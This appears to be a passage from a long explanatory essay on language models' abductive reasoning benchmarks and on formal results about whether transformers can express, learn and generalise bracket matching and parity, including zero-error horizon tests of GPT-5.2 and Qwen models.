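| Qwen 3.5 2B | 65.3 / 74.7 | 8.0 / 20.7 |

The four larger models are now about as good at ART as the three-person vote. Their order means little, because each dataset contributed only 50 items. With a sample that small, a score of 90% is uncertain by about 8 points either way. None of the eight was among the strongest models of late 2026, so the table probably understates what language models could do by then.

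Long detective stories are harder. In True Detective, the reader has to pick the culprit from a list of suspects, and the best model in AbductionBench solved 73.3% of the mysteries. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from April 2026, reported a much lower 42.9% for GPT-5.4. That was slightly below the 47% of an average human solver, although the best human solvers exceed 80%. Some of the improvement may come from the prompt, since one of AbductionBench's prompts warned that the obvious reading is usually wrong. The survey also included murder mysteries from another dataset, MuSR, on which people scored 92.1% and the best model, GPT-4o, only 68.0%.

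### What Jev can and cannot do

AbductionBench also included Jev, a commercial product from TypeSafe AI that is not a language model. Jev takes a question with a fixed list of answers, chooses one, and gives a probability for each. It writes no text. The company calls it a "System One" model, using psychologists' term for fast, intuitive judgement.

Jev scored 86.7% on ART, better than the direct answers of all four small models, though two of them caught up when they wrote out their reasoning. On e-CARE, another set of short questions about everyday causes, it scored 88.0%, and only two of the sixteen language-model results were higher. But on True Detective it scored 36.0%, far behind the best language model.

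Those raw scores are not quite comparable, because a guess between two explanations is more likely to be right than a guess among about four suspects. A fairer measure is how far each system got from the chance score to a perfect score. For Jev on ART, this is (86.7 − 50) ÷ 50, or 73%.

| | ART | True Detective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score from guessing | 50 | about 25 |
| Jev | 86.7 | 36.0 |
| Best language model | 94.0 | 73.3 |
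| Distance covered by Jev | 73% | 15% |
| Distance covered by the best language model | 88% | 64% |

Jev still falls much further than the language model. It also did so on difficult medical cases, where Jev scored 50.7% and the best language model scored 74.7%. Salimi and colleagues conclude that a fast decision system can choose between explanations when the evidence is compact, but cannot combine the many clues in a long case.

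This is the benchmark's most informative comparison because it separates two abilities that a single score for "abduction" would combine. A system evidently doesn't need to write out steps to choose well between short explanations. But TypeSafe AI has not disclosed Jev's design or training data, so outsiders can't tell whether it works by weighing cues or whether it has seen the ART stories before. Length also isn't the only thing that makes the mysteries hard, since their writers plant false clues.

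### Coming up with an explanation

When Salimi and colleagues asked models to write an explanation for the ART stories instead of choosing one, the average score fell from 84.5% to 38.2%. This seems to strongly support the suspicion McCauley raised about Churchland's theory, that recognising a good explanation is much easier than finding one.

Most of that drop may come from the scoring, however. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged each answer by comparing it with a reference explanation. For example, the explanation that Carl left the shop frustrated because he had forgotten his wallet would fit the story well, but it does not match the reference. The researchers looked at samples of the judge's verdicts but did not systematically measure how often it was wrong. The April survey, which used a looser standard on the same dataset, counted 94% of GPT-5.4's explanations as valid, and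 the model's explanation beat the human-written one in 71% of comparisons. In 2019 the best model had produced a valid explanation only 45% of the time, against 96% for people. Language models now seem good at thinking of ordinary explanations for everyday events.

Medicine gives better evidence of a gap between finding and choosing explanations, since few diagnoses fit a case and a near miss is usually wrong. The survey used DDXPlus, a set of patients' symptoms and histories. GPT-5.4 put the right disease in its top three 98.7% of the time when it ranked diseases from a list, but only 63.0% of the time when it had to name them itself. The list presumably helps because it includes rare diseases the model might otherwise miss and rules out thousands of others.

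In AbductionBench, writing out the reasoning helped when a model had to derive the explanation by chaining facts together, but it often hurt when the task was open-ended. Qwen 3.5 4B's score rose from 13.3% to 68.0% on NeuLR, which asks for the missing fact in a logic puzzle. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 76.7% to 64.7% when it had to propose mechanisms for findings in materials research.

Models also made more errors when they wrote longer reasoning. On short inputs, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it wrote two steps and 53.1% when it wrote eight. Models may write more when a case is hard, so this doesn't show that the extra steps caused the errors.

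### Changing and testing an explanation

An investigator often has to form a view early and revise it later. Salimi and colleagues tested this by asking the model to name the groups responsible for real cyberattacks. The model received the evidence over four to six turns and answered after each one.

In 314 of the 400 runs, the model named the same group at every turn. Only 79 of the 400 final answers were correct, so in at least 235 runs the model gave the same wrong answer throughout. The model went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one in only seven runs. The smallest model changed its answer more often, in 48% of its runs, but never ended on the right group.

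The obvious interpretation is that models stick to their first hypothesis, whereas Holmes should drop his when he sees that the street is dry. But a model that knows little about hacker groups could also keep a wrong answer because it can't interpret the later clues. The researchers had switched off the models' built-in reasoning for these runs (or set it to the minimum for Gemini, where it cannot be switched off), and they did not test people on the same cases. The result is therefore a reason for caution about models in this setting, but it does not establish a fixed limit on what they can do.

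Models were not very good at asking for evidence either. In the datasets where they had to request it, only 35% of runs began with a question or action that the judge considered relevant. Those runs ended with the right answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the others. A relevant first step may help a model reach the right answer, or a model that already understands the case may be better at both. The share of relevant questions and actions fell as runs went on, from 52% to 25% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, partly because the hard cases lasted longest.

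Training can improve at least some of these habits. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained four small models by reinforcement learning. They rewarded correct answers, but also reasoning that covered all the evidence and moved from the evidence to an explanation. In one of their ART examples, Brad gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling happily. He has made a wish, either on a shooting star or with a penny. A model rewarded only for correct answers chose the star and explained that Brad must have seen its reflection in the water. The model with the extra rewards chose the penny and pointed out that Brad was looking at the fountain.

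On 11 tasks not used in training, models trained with the new method scored an average of 7.4 points higher than the base models and 2.7 points higher than models trained on correct answers alone. Their scores also improved on every control task unrelated to finding explanations, so they may have become better at reading carefully in general rather than at explanation in particular.

### When the direction of a rule matters

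Everyday stories contain so many cues that a model can answer correctly without using the logical form of the problem. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) removed most of those cues in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*. Each of their 216 problems gives a rule and an observation, and the model has to choose whether a statement, its negation, or "neither" would explain the observation.

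If everything sold at a certain shop is waterproof, the hypothesis that these shoes came from the shop would explain why they are waterproof. If instead everything waterproof is sold at the shop, it follows that the shoes are sold there, but that doesn't explain why they are waterproof, so the right answer is "neither". The same difficulty arose with the flagpole, where a valid derivation also ran in the wrong direction for an explanation.

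GPT-4 chose the logical consequence in every problem with this reversed form. "Neither" was the correct answer to half of all the problems, and GPT-4 got all of those wrong. It scored 41.7% overall, compared with 72.2% on matching problems that asked only what followed from the premises.

Surface features also seem to have influenced GPT-4, which made the errors one would expect from a system that relies on how a problem sounds. When the word "no" or "not" appeared in a problem, it picked the negative hypothesis 68% of the time, though this was right in only 17% of such cases. It also did worse when the rule contradicted common sense, as in a problem about a sweet restaurant where everything is spicy.

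The study appeared in March 2026 but tested only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, which were already old. The researchers also limited answers to ten tokens, too few for a chain of thought. With eight solved examples in the prompt, the larger Llama model's score rose from 37.0% to 75.5%, so some of the failures came from not understanding what kind of answer was required. GPT-4's score fell with the same examples. People might struggle too. Abe and colleagues expected people to do better at explaining than at deduction, but did not test this.

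The April survey found a similar difference when it pooled results from three earlier studies, with a median score of 42.5% for finding explanations and about 80% for deduction. But the pooled tasks differed in much more than the type of reasoning, and some of the "explanations" were missing facts in formal puzzles. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that language models are better at judging explanations than at following rules. Scores also varied widely among formal puzzles. In the survey's own tests, GPT-5.4 found the missing fact 99.6% of the time in one dataset and 21.5% in another, where several facts could often have filled the gap but the scoring was strict. "Abduction" covers too many different tasks for a single score to mean much.

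### Weighing clues and ruling out suspects

Some critics think that language models only appear to explain. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that people infer a real fire from smoke because they know that fire causes smoke, whereas a model produces the word "fire" because the two words often occur together as cause and effect in its training data. The paper predicts that a model may fail on a puzzle with a twist unlike anything in that data. This prediction has held up only moderately well, since the best model now solves most of the True Detective mysteries, which are full of twists. But those puzzles are from 2023 or earlier, so models may have seen some of the solutions.

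Choosing between short explanations behaves like pattern judgement. BERT scored 66.6% on ART when it saw only the end of each story and 63.5% when it saw only the beginning, compared with about 69% when it saw both. Losing half the evidence made a small difference, whereas losing one digit in the parity task reduces anyone to guessing. BERT also scored 59.5% from the two explanations alone, so part of its score came from the way people write bad explanations. Thinking of an ordinary cause for an ordinary event probably works much the same way.

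Ruling out suspects is different. In one AbductionBench mystery, a killer stabs a customer named Louis in a department store fitting room. A salesman sees Louis alive at 10:36 and finds him dead at 11:10. The four suspects' movements are as follows.

| Suspect | Movements |
| --- | --- |
| Ed | Had left the fitting room by 10:25 |
| Gene | Browsed shirts and left without trying anything on |
| George | Arrived at 10:50, ordered trousers at the till until after 11:00, then left |
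| Justin | Entered the fitting room at 10:45, left the department at 11:04 |

Only Justin is known to have been in the fitting room at the right time. GPT-5.6 Luna listed when he went in and came out, called him a likely suspect, and then answered Ed. It picked out the important clues but did not use them to eliminate anyone. The answer depends on comparing each suspect's times with Louis's, so a general sense of who seems suspicious is of little use. Misplacing one time can wrongly rule out the murderer, just as miscounting one bracket can make an unbalanced string look balanced.

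This is a single case, and the model might have failed because it misread the story or lost track of the times. Bracket strings have no story to misread, so it is much easier to work out what goes wrong.

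## Why is matching brackets hard for a transformer?

Bracket strings are simple enough for researchers to prove what a transformer is able to do with them. In these proofs "hard" can mean three things, which people often run together:

- A transformer cannot express a task if no setting of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, gives the right answer every time.
- It does not learn the task if a good setting exists but training fails to find it.
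- It does not generalise if training finds a setting that works on strings of the lengths it trained on, but fails on longer ones.

A transformer can in principle match brackets of a single kind, though the method becomes more fragile as the string gets longer. It can in principle compute parity too, but a solution is hard to learn through training, and the learned solutions break down on longer strings.

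### How averaging dilutes a single symbol

The textbook procedure keeps a whole-number count, but each layer of a transformer takes weighted averages, which do not preserve totals. Suppose a layer gives every digit of a parity string the same weight. In a string of ten digits with five 1s, changing a 0 to a 1 raises the average from 0.5 to 0.6. In a string of a thousand digits with 500 1s, the same change raises the average from 0.5 to 0.501. The extra 1 switches the right answer between even and odd in both strings, but it moves the average a hundred times less in the longer one.

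The weights don't have to be equal, so a layer could try to concentrate on the symbols that matter. It gives each position a score, and the weight of a position is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all positions. Since the parameters are fixed, the scores stay within some range. If that range is −2 to 2, the largest weight that one position can get in a string of n symbols is

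1 ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × e⁻⁴)

This is about 0.36 for 100 symbols, 0.005 for 10,000 and 0.00005 for a million.

Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that stacking several such layers does not remove the problem. Changing one symbol other than the last changes the vector from which the transformer makes its prediction by at most C/n, where n is the length of the string and C depends on the parameters and the number of layers, but not on n.

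For parity, Hahn considered a model that predicts the next symbol of a string that may end only after an even number of 1s. Two strings that differ in one digit need different predictions, but when they are long the model's vectors for them are almost identical, and so are its probabilities. Its score gets closer and closer to that of a guesser who knows only how common each symbol is. (The score here is cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the symbol that actually comes next.)

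Matching brackets of two kinds is similarly hard. The next closing bracket must be round after "([]" and square after "[[]", though the two strings differ only in their first symbol. In a long string, the bracket that determines the answer may be far back among thousands of others and have almost no influence on the prediction. Hahn proved that the model's score therefore stays at least a fixed amount worse than the best possible score, however long the strings become.

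This does not prove that the model answers wrongly. A model that gives the right bracket a probability of 50.01% scores poorly but still picks it. Hahn could not rule out correct answers with such thin margins, because proving that limit on accuracy would also settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

The result is stronger for hard attention, a simplified design in which each position copies only from the single highest-scoring position. No transformer of this kind can recognise parity or balanced brackets at every length, even with only one kind of bracket. Hahn proves this by fixing a small share of the symbols so that they attract the attention of every layer. The output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however many there are. For parity, flipping one of the ignored digits changes the right answer but not the output. For brackets, the string begins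 with a block of opening brackets and ends with a block of closing ones, so the ignored symbols in between can still make it balanced or unbalanced.

Hard attention works well when a single symbol can decide the answer. To check that a string contains no 0, the transformer looks for a 0 and rejects the string if it finds one, much as Holmes decided against rain when he saw a dry street.

Hahn's results have two limits. First, they apply to a fixed transformer as strings grow without end. For any maximum length, it is possible to build a transformer that makes no mistakes up to that length, though it may need more layers or larger parameters. Second, the result for ordinary soft attention assumes that small changes in a layer's input cause only proportionately small changes in its output. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step in most real transformers, can break this assumption.

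### A two-layer bracket matcher

Soft attention can count brackets of one kind despite this dilution. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, collected recipes for setting a transformer's parameters by hand instead of training them. Their recipe for balanced brackets, which they adapted from work by Bhattamishra and colleagues in 2020, needs two layers:

1. Represent each opening bracket as +1 and each closing bracket as −1.
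2. At every position, the first attention layer averages these numbers over all the symbols so far, with equal weights. The result is the running balance divided by the position.
3. A small network turns any negative average into a positive flag of the same size. If the average is zero or positive, the flag is 0.
4. The second attention layer averages the flags.
5. The string is balanced if, at the last position, the average from step 2 and the average of the flags are both exactly 0.

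Here is the recipe at work on five opening brackets followed by six closing ones.

| Position | 1 to 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ) | ) | ) | ) |
| Running balance | 1 to 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average so far | 1 | 4/6 | 3/7 | 2/8 | 1/9 | 0 | −1/11 |
| Flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/11 |

The second layer averages ten zeros and one flag:

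(0 + 0 + … + 0 + 1/11) ÷ 11 = 1/121

Both final numbers differ from 0, so the string is unbalanced. The first number alone would be enough here, but not for "())(()", the string that fooled the judge who relied on rough cues. Its running balance ends at 0, so its final average is also 0. The averages after each symbol are 1, 0, −1/3, 0, 1/5 and 0. The third symbol therefore gets a flag of 1/3, and the average of the six flags is 1/18.

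Hahn's impossibility proof for hard attention does not apply to this recipe, because the recipe spreads attention equally over all positions instead of picking one. The recipe is also consistent with Hahn's result for soft attention. Reversing one bracket changes the final average by only 2/n, so each bracket's influence shrinks as the input grows, as Hahn described.

The transformer represents the count as a graded quantity rather than a whole number, and the gap between a balanced string and a slightly unbalanced one narrows as the string grows. The next table gives the two final numbers for strings like the one above, which have one more closing bracket than opening brackets.

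| Length | Final average | Average of the flags |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | −0.09 | 0.008 |
| 101 | −0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1,001 | −0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 10,001 | −0.0001 | 0.00000001 |

A balanced string gives 0 in both columns at every length. An arithmetic error of 0.002 would not matter at 11 brackets, but at 1,001 it could completely hide the string's mistake. If the string ends with the extra closing bracket and then an opening bracket, the final average is 0, and only the much smaller number in the last column shows that the string is unbalanced. The bracket matcher therefore has to distinguish zero from numbers very close to it, whereas Holmes only needed to see which of two explanations was ahead.

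The last step, deciding whether the string is balanced, is also awkward because the small network inside each layer computes a continuous function. It cannot jump from "balanced" at exactly 0 to "unbalanced" just beside it. A transformer can therefore match brackets only if either someone checks the two numbers outside the network or the designer builds in a threshold below which a number counts as 0. With the outside check, one set of parameters works at every length, provided the arithmetic is exact. With the threshold, the designer must choose a maximum length in advance, because for strings of up to n brackets the threshold has to be about 1/n for the final average and 1/n² for the flags.

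Transformers trained on brackets learn something like this method in practice, according to Yang, Watson and colleagues.

### Several kinds of bracket

With several kinds of bracket, the transformer also has to identify which opening bracket each closing one should match. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) made the task easier by limiting the depth, the number of brackets open at once. This limit is reasonable for modeling human language, where clauses rarely nest more than three deep in the middle of other clauses.

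Their first construction uses hard attention and cancels pairs from the inside out. In each layer, every bracket looks at the nearest uncancelled bracket on either side. If an opening bracket directly faces a closing one of the same kind, both cancel. If the kinds differ, the layer records an error. Take "[([])()]", which has a depth of 3:

| Layer | What cancels | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
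| 1 | The inner "[]" and the separate "()" | [ ] |
| 2 | The "()" that enclosed the inner pair | [ ] |
| 3 | The outer "[]" | nothing |

A fourth layer checks that everything has cancelled without an error. In general, the method needs one more layer than the maximum depth, however long the string is. It also catches "([)]", because in the first layer the square opening bracket is followed by a round closing one.

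The second construction predicts which symbols may come next, and needs only two layers of soft attention for any depth limit. The first layer computes the running balance divided by the position, as in the one-kind recipe, and layer normalisation helps turn the result into a code for the current depth. In the second layer, each position uses this code to find the latest opening bracket at the same depth, which the next closing bracket must match. The codes for different depths become more alike as the depth limit D rises. The guaranteed difference in similarity is 1/(10D²), which is about 0.011 for a limit of 3 and 0.001 for a limit of 10.

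Limiting the nesting depth avoids Hahn's impossibility result for hard attention, but both constructions still need numbers whose precision grows with the length of the string. To find a particular bracket, a transformer must distinguish between positions, which takes about 10 bits for a thousand positions and 20 for a million. Yao and colleagues proved that hard attention cannot work with substantially fewer bits, even for a depth of 2. This requirement is mild, since doubling the length adds only one bit, but a computer that stores every number with a fixed number of bits will lack the necessary precision beyond some length.

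Yao and colleagues also trained transformers on strings with eight kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The training strings had up to 700 symbols and the test strings had between 701 and 1,400. All the models with at least two layers predicted closing brackets almost perfectly at the training lengths. On the longer strings, models using the two standard methods of encoding position failed, while a version that received the position as a single steadily rising number remained almost perfect. One of the standard methods learns a separate vector for each position, and training never adjusted the vectors beyond position 700. The models that failed could express the task and had learned it at the training lengths, so they failed only to generalise to longer strings.

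### What fits into one forward pass

Constructions show what a transformer can do, and other proofs establish limits on what any transformer of fixed depth can do in one forward pass. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) compares transformers with circuits built from threshold gates. Each gate receives some bits and outputs 1 if at least (or at most) a certain number of them are 1. The circuits may have many gates, but the longest path from input to output must not grow with the length of the string. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve.

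Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer whose numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length can solve only problems in TC⁰. Chiang (2024) later extended this limit to precision far beyond anything practical in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*. If widely held but unproved assumptions are true, no transformer can, in one pass, solve every system of linear equations or decide whether an arbitrary set of logical conditions can all be true together.

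The limit does not rule out parity. For four digits, the circuit needs one gate for each of the questions "at least one 1?", "at least two?", "at least three?" and "at least four?". A final gate combines the answers with alternating signs. For 1101 this gives

1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1

so the number of 1s is odd. For 1100 it gives 1 − 1 + 0 − 0 = 0, so the number is even. Longer strings need more gates but no more layers. One-kind brackets are also within the limit. The running balance seems to require one step after another, but addition gives the same result in any order, so a parallel machine can work out all the balances at once.

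The limit probably does matter in a shell game. Someone puts five different objects under five cups and swaps the cups two at a time, and the player has to say where each object ended up. The answer depends on the order of the swaps in a way that no known shallow circuit can handle. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier results showing that transformers of fixed depth can express every task of this type whose underlying algebra is "solvable", and probably none of the others. The algebra of swaps is solvable for four cups but not for five.

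Merrill and Sabharwal suspected that the limit comes from parallel processing, which also makes it practical to train transformers on enormous amounts of text. If so, any equally parallel design would have similar limits, though they called this idea speculative. Their proof covers a single forward pass, so it does not apply to a model that writes out steps and reads them back. It also covers only sufficiently large inputs, and they said a transformer may solve small cases of these problems easily.

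So a transformer can express parity and balanced brackets of one kind, at least with soft attention and enough precision, but it probably cannot express the game with five cups.

### Why parity is hard to learn

David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer for parity by hand in 2022. They relied on layer normalisation, which divides a vector by the spread of its values and so can turn a tiny difference into a large one. But they could not get ordinary training to find such a solution. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why training fails to find one.

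Their explanation uses sensitivity, the number of single symbols in a string whose change would change the right answer. The average over all strings of a given length measures how sensitive a task is. The averages for strings of 101 digits are as follows.

| Task | Average sensitivity |
| --- | --- |
| Is the number of 1s even? (parity) | 101 |
| Are there more 1s than 0s? (majority) | about 8 |
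| Is the first digit a 1? | 1 |

Majority has a low average because a single digit matters only when the 1s and 0s are almost tied, which is rare.

Hahn and Rofin then asked how much the output of a transformer that computes one of these tasks changes when all its parameters are shifted by a tiny random amount. They measured the average squared change, with +1 as the output for one answer and −1 for the other. For very long strings and a sufficiently wide network, this change is at least roughly the average sensitivity divided by the string length. For majority, that ratio is about 0.08 at 101 digits and falls towards 0 as the strings grow, so the theorem gives no particular reason to expect difficulty. For parity, the ratio is 1 at every length, and a change of 1 is as bad as replacing every answer with 0, halfway between "even" and "odd".

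The reason is dilution. One digit in a long string makes only a tiny difference to an average, so the transformer has to magnify that difference enormously for it to determine the answer. This also magnifies any slight error in the parameters. A solution for parity is therefore an isolated point, surrounded by settings that work much worse. Training moves in small steps towards lower error, and no broad slope leads to such a point. Even if training lands close by, the remaining error will make the answers wrong once the strings are long enough.

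Hahn and Rofin's experiments on small transformers were consistent with this. They trained models on strings of 4 to 30 digits, ten times for each task and length. For parity, the solutions became steadily more delicate as the strings got longer. For majority and the first digit, they were far less delicate and changed little with length. In runs with 25 digits, the models suddenly became more delicate when they began to get parity right. Training succeeded in these runs, so transformers can learn parity for short strings, though it gets harder as the strings grow.

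The difficulty seems specific to transformers. Older recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update a stored state, learn parity easily and apply it correctly to longer strings.

In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin made up random yes-or-no rules for strings of ten binary digits, trained transformers on the answers for some of the 1,024 possible strings, and examined the models' answers for the rest. The rules the models learned were less sensitive than the true ones, meaning that small changes to the input changed the answer less often. This tendency helps with a task like choosing between rain and the sprinkler, but makes parity harder to learn. The experiment is some of the best evidence for a built-in leaning towards pattern judgement, though the models were very small, and the theory covers transformers in which every position can attend to the whole string, unlike GPT-style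 models.

The theory fits brackets less neatly. Reversing any bracket in a balanced string makes it unbalanced, so a balanced string of ten brackets has a sensitivity of 10, the highest possible. But only 42 of the 1,024 strings of ten brackets are balanced. Each has ten unbalanced neighbours, so the average sensitivity over all the strings is

2 × 42 × 10 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.8

which is lower than for reading the first digit. (The 2 is there because each reversal counts once from the balanced string and once from its neighbour.) On random strings, brackets should therefore be easy to learn, mainly because "unbalanced" is nearly always right. The difficulty is concentrated in balanced strings and near misses.

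### What carries over to longer strings

A model that has really learned a procedure should be able to apply it to strings longer than any it trained on. Researchers now have a fairly good theory of when transformers do this. It relies on C-RASP, a small programming language that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024. A C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, add and subtract such counts, and compare the results. Balanced brackets of one kind need only two lines:

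1. Flag a position if there have been more closing brackets than opening ones up to that point.
2. Accept the string if the number of flags is 0 and there are equally many opening and closing brackets.

This is the same two-layer recipe, using counts instead of averages. No C-RASP program computes parity at every length, because C-RASP programs can compare counts but cannot test whether a count is even.

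Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved that an idealised learner generalises to longer strings on tasks that have a C-RASP program. Among the transformers that are right about every string up to half its maximum length, the learner picks one that is close to the simplest by a particular measure. Once the maximum length is large enough, that transformer is also right about the longer strings, up to the maximum. Real training does not search in this way, and the theorem gives no figure for "large enough". Still, C-RASP has worked well as a rule of thumb. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes it as highly predictive of trained transformers, which tend to generalise on the tasks it can express and fail on those it can't.

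Apart from parity, the standard example of a failure is the "flip-flop", where the model has to track only the latest of several instructions. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) uses an example of coloured objects in a bag to show how close such a task can be to one that generalises. If the instructions to add and remove a colour always alternate, the model can determine whether the colour is in the bag by comparing how often each has occurred. But if a colour already in the bag can be added again with no effect, counting no longer works. After "add, add, remove", the colour is gone although the additions outnumber the removals, so the model has to find the latest instruction.

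Yang, Veseli and colleagues determined exactly which regular languages (the tasks that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do) have a C-RASP program. They are the ones that can be built, in a precise algebraic sense, from balanced brackets of limited depth. Matching brackets is therefore the basic skill in this theory, and parity cannot be built from it.

They tested the theory on 125 languages. For each one, they trained small GPT-2-style models on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Models for languages with a C-RASP program stayed almost perfectly accurate far beyond the training length, while the accuracy of the others soon fell sharply. Two of the languages look almost the same, with one containing the strings made of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" and the other those made of "ab" and "aabb".

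Only the language with "bbaa" has a C-RASP program. In the language with "aabb", there is one more "a" than "b" both after "a" and after "aab", but a second "a" may follow only in the first case. The model therefore has to distinguish entering the block from leaving it. The language with "bbaa" has the same ambiguity after "b" and after "bba", but a further count resolves it. When "b" is ahead by one, another "b" always leads further into the block and an "a" always leads out, so the model can count one against the other. In the language with "aabb", when "a" is ahead by one, a "b" might end either block, so no such count stays reliable.

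Yang, Veseli and colleagues reported the best of several successful runs for each language, which makes the failures more convincing than the successes. They also removed position information and put a separator between the symbols, so that a model couldn't answer from the latest symbol alone. Commercial language models don't have these restrictions and are trained on much other text, so they may succeed and fail on different languages.

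Parity on strings with at most 50 ones seemed to be a counterexample to the rule of thumb. C-RASP can express it, because a program can list the acceptable counts (0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50), but transformers still fail to generalise on it. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explained this by the amount of training data required. The list grows in proportion to the largest count allowed, and by their calculation the number of training examples that guarantees success grows exponentially with that count. A question like "are there more than 50 ones?" needs only a short program at any limit, and the number of examples for such questions grows far more slowly. The exponential figure is an upper bound, so that much data would be enough but may not be necessary, though the failures in experiments suggest that the requirement is large.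 Their bounds do not cover the bracket program, which compares two counts and then counts the results.

The answers to the three questions differ from task to task, even for transformers trained on nothing else.

| Task | Can a transformer express it? | Does training find a solution? | Does it work on longer strings? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brackets of one kind | Yes, with enough precision | Yes | Yes, in theory, after training on long enough strings |
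| Several kinds, limited depth | Yes, with enough precision | Yes | Yes, if the position encoding is suitable |
| Blocks of "ab" and "aabb" | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parity | Yes, with layer normalisation | For short strings | No |

None of these results explains why GPT-5.2 accepted an unbalanced string of eleven brackets. At that length, the two-layer recipe has margins of 0.09 and 0.008, which ordinary computer arithmetic can easily resolve. The proofs about what transformers cannot do apply only to much longer strings, and a model of that size is large enough to implement a correct method. The mistake more likely comes from what training on ordinary text led the model to compute, which the theory does not determine.

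## How far can models count without writing anything down?

Sato found GPT-5.2's bracket error by asking the model about every possible string, shortest first, until it got one wrong. The study, from January 2026, proposes measuring reliability by the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model answers every instance correctly. Each horizon comes with a specific question that the model failed, so anyone can check it.

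GPT-5.2 reached these horizons with direct answers:

| Task | Zero-error horizon | Questions answered without a mistake | A question it got wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parity | 4 digits | 30 | 11000 |
| Balanced brackets | 10 brackets | 2,046 | Five opening brackets, then six closing ones |
| Multiplication | Numbers up to 126 | 15,876 | 127 × 82 |

The third column is the one to compare, because the sizes mean different things. A model could have memorised the answers for parity strings of up to four digits, because there are so few of them.

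The parity and bracket failures are surprising in a model this strong. The string 11000 contains two 1s, so the answer is "even", and tiny transformers have learned parity on longer strings. The model also failed on the same bracket string that the two-layer recipe correctly rejected.

The reasoning version of GPT-5.2 also often failed on the bracket string in the web interface. Petty et al. (2026) gave reasoning models a set of grammar rules and asked whether a string obeyed them. Bracket matching is a simple case of this task. As the problems became more complex, the models wrote less and moved from working through an algorithm to guessing. This could explain GPT-5.2's mistake only if models also skip the working when a problem looks too easy to need it, because a string of eleven brackets is not complex.

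### Why a high accuracy means little here

Of the 2,046 strings of one to ten brackets, 64 are balanced (1 + 2 + 5 + 14 + 42, for lengths 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10). A judge who always says "unbalanced" is therefore right about 1,982 strings, or 96.9%. The judge who checks only the first bracket, the last bracket and the totals makes 35 mistakes instead of 64.

| Judge | Accuracy up to 10 brackets | Zero-error horizon |
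| --- | --- | --- |
| Always says "unbalanced" | 96.9% | 1 |
| Checks the two ends and the totals | 98.3% | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 10 |

The horizon separates these three far more clearly than accuracy does. It also implies that GPT-5.2 must have rejected all 28 of the ten-bracket strings that fool the second judge, so whatever method it uses on short strings is better than those cues.

Both crude judges correctly classify the string that GPT-5.2 got wrong. The string has eleven brackets, an odd number, so it cannot be balanced. My best guess is that its shape misled GPT-5.2, because balanced strings often look like this one, with a block of opening brackets followed by a block of closing ones.

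 Nobody has tested that explanation.

The horizon has its own weakness, because a single error sets it and the number of strings doubles with each added bracket. If a model's errors are random and unrelated to length, an error rate of one string in 100 will probably keep it from getting past length 5, since there are 126 strings of up to six brackets. To have an even chance of getting through length 10, it must err on only about one string in 3,000. GPT-5.2's horizon of 10 is therefore compatible with a very low error rate, and one failure at length 11 doesn't show that the model usually fails there.

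A model can be more accurate than another and still have a shorter horizon. In Sato's multiplication tests on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, the model with 3 billion parameters made fewer mistakes than the one with 1.5 billion (2,032 against 2,360) but had a shorter horizon.

### Do larger models multiply by rule?

Sato tested whether larger models in the Qwen2.5 family rely less on memory and more on rules than smaller ones. The tests covered all 9,801 products of two whole numbers from 1 to 99.

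| Parameters | Wrong answers | Wrong by exactly 10, 20, … or 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 4,412 | 58% |
| 7 billion | 668 | 84% |
| 72 billion | 141 | 90% |

Small models did better on products that appear often in C4, a large collection of web text. The correlation between a product's frequency and a correct answer was 0.27 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest, which suggests the largest model relied much less on having seen the product before.

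Part of that fall is automatic, though. When a model gets almost everything right, nothing can correlate strongly with its few mistakes. If we ignore ties in the frequencies, the highest possible rank correlation is

√(3 × share wrong × share right)

The maximum possible correlation is about 0.86 for the smallest model, which got 45% wrong, and 0.21 for the largest, which got 1.4% wrong. So the correlation fell from roughly a third of its maximum to a fifth. This is still a change in the direction Sato describes, but a much smaller one.

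The errors in the last column look like slips in long multiplication. For 34 × 29 = 986, an answer of 1,006 has the right last digit and is off by 20, as if someone had carried wrongly. If errors of up to 100 were random, only one in ten would be a multiple of ten, so even the smallest model's 58% is far above chance.

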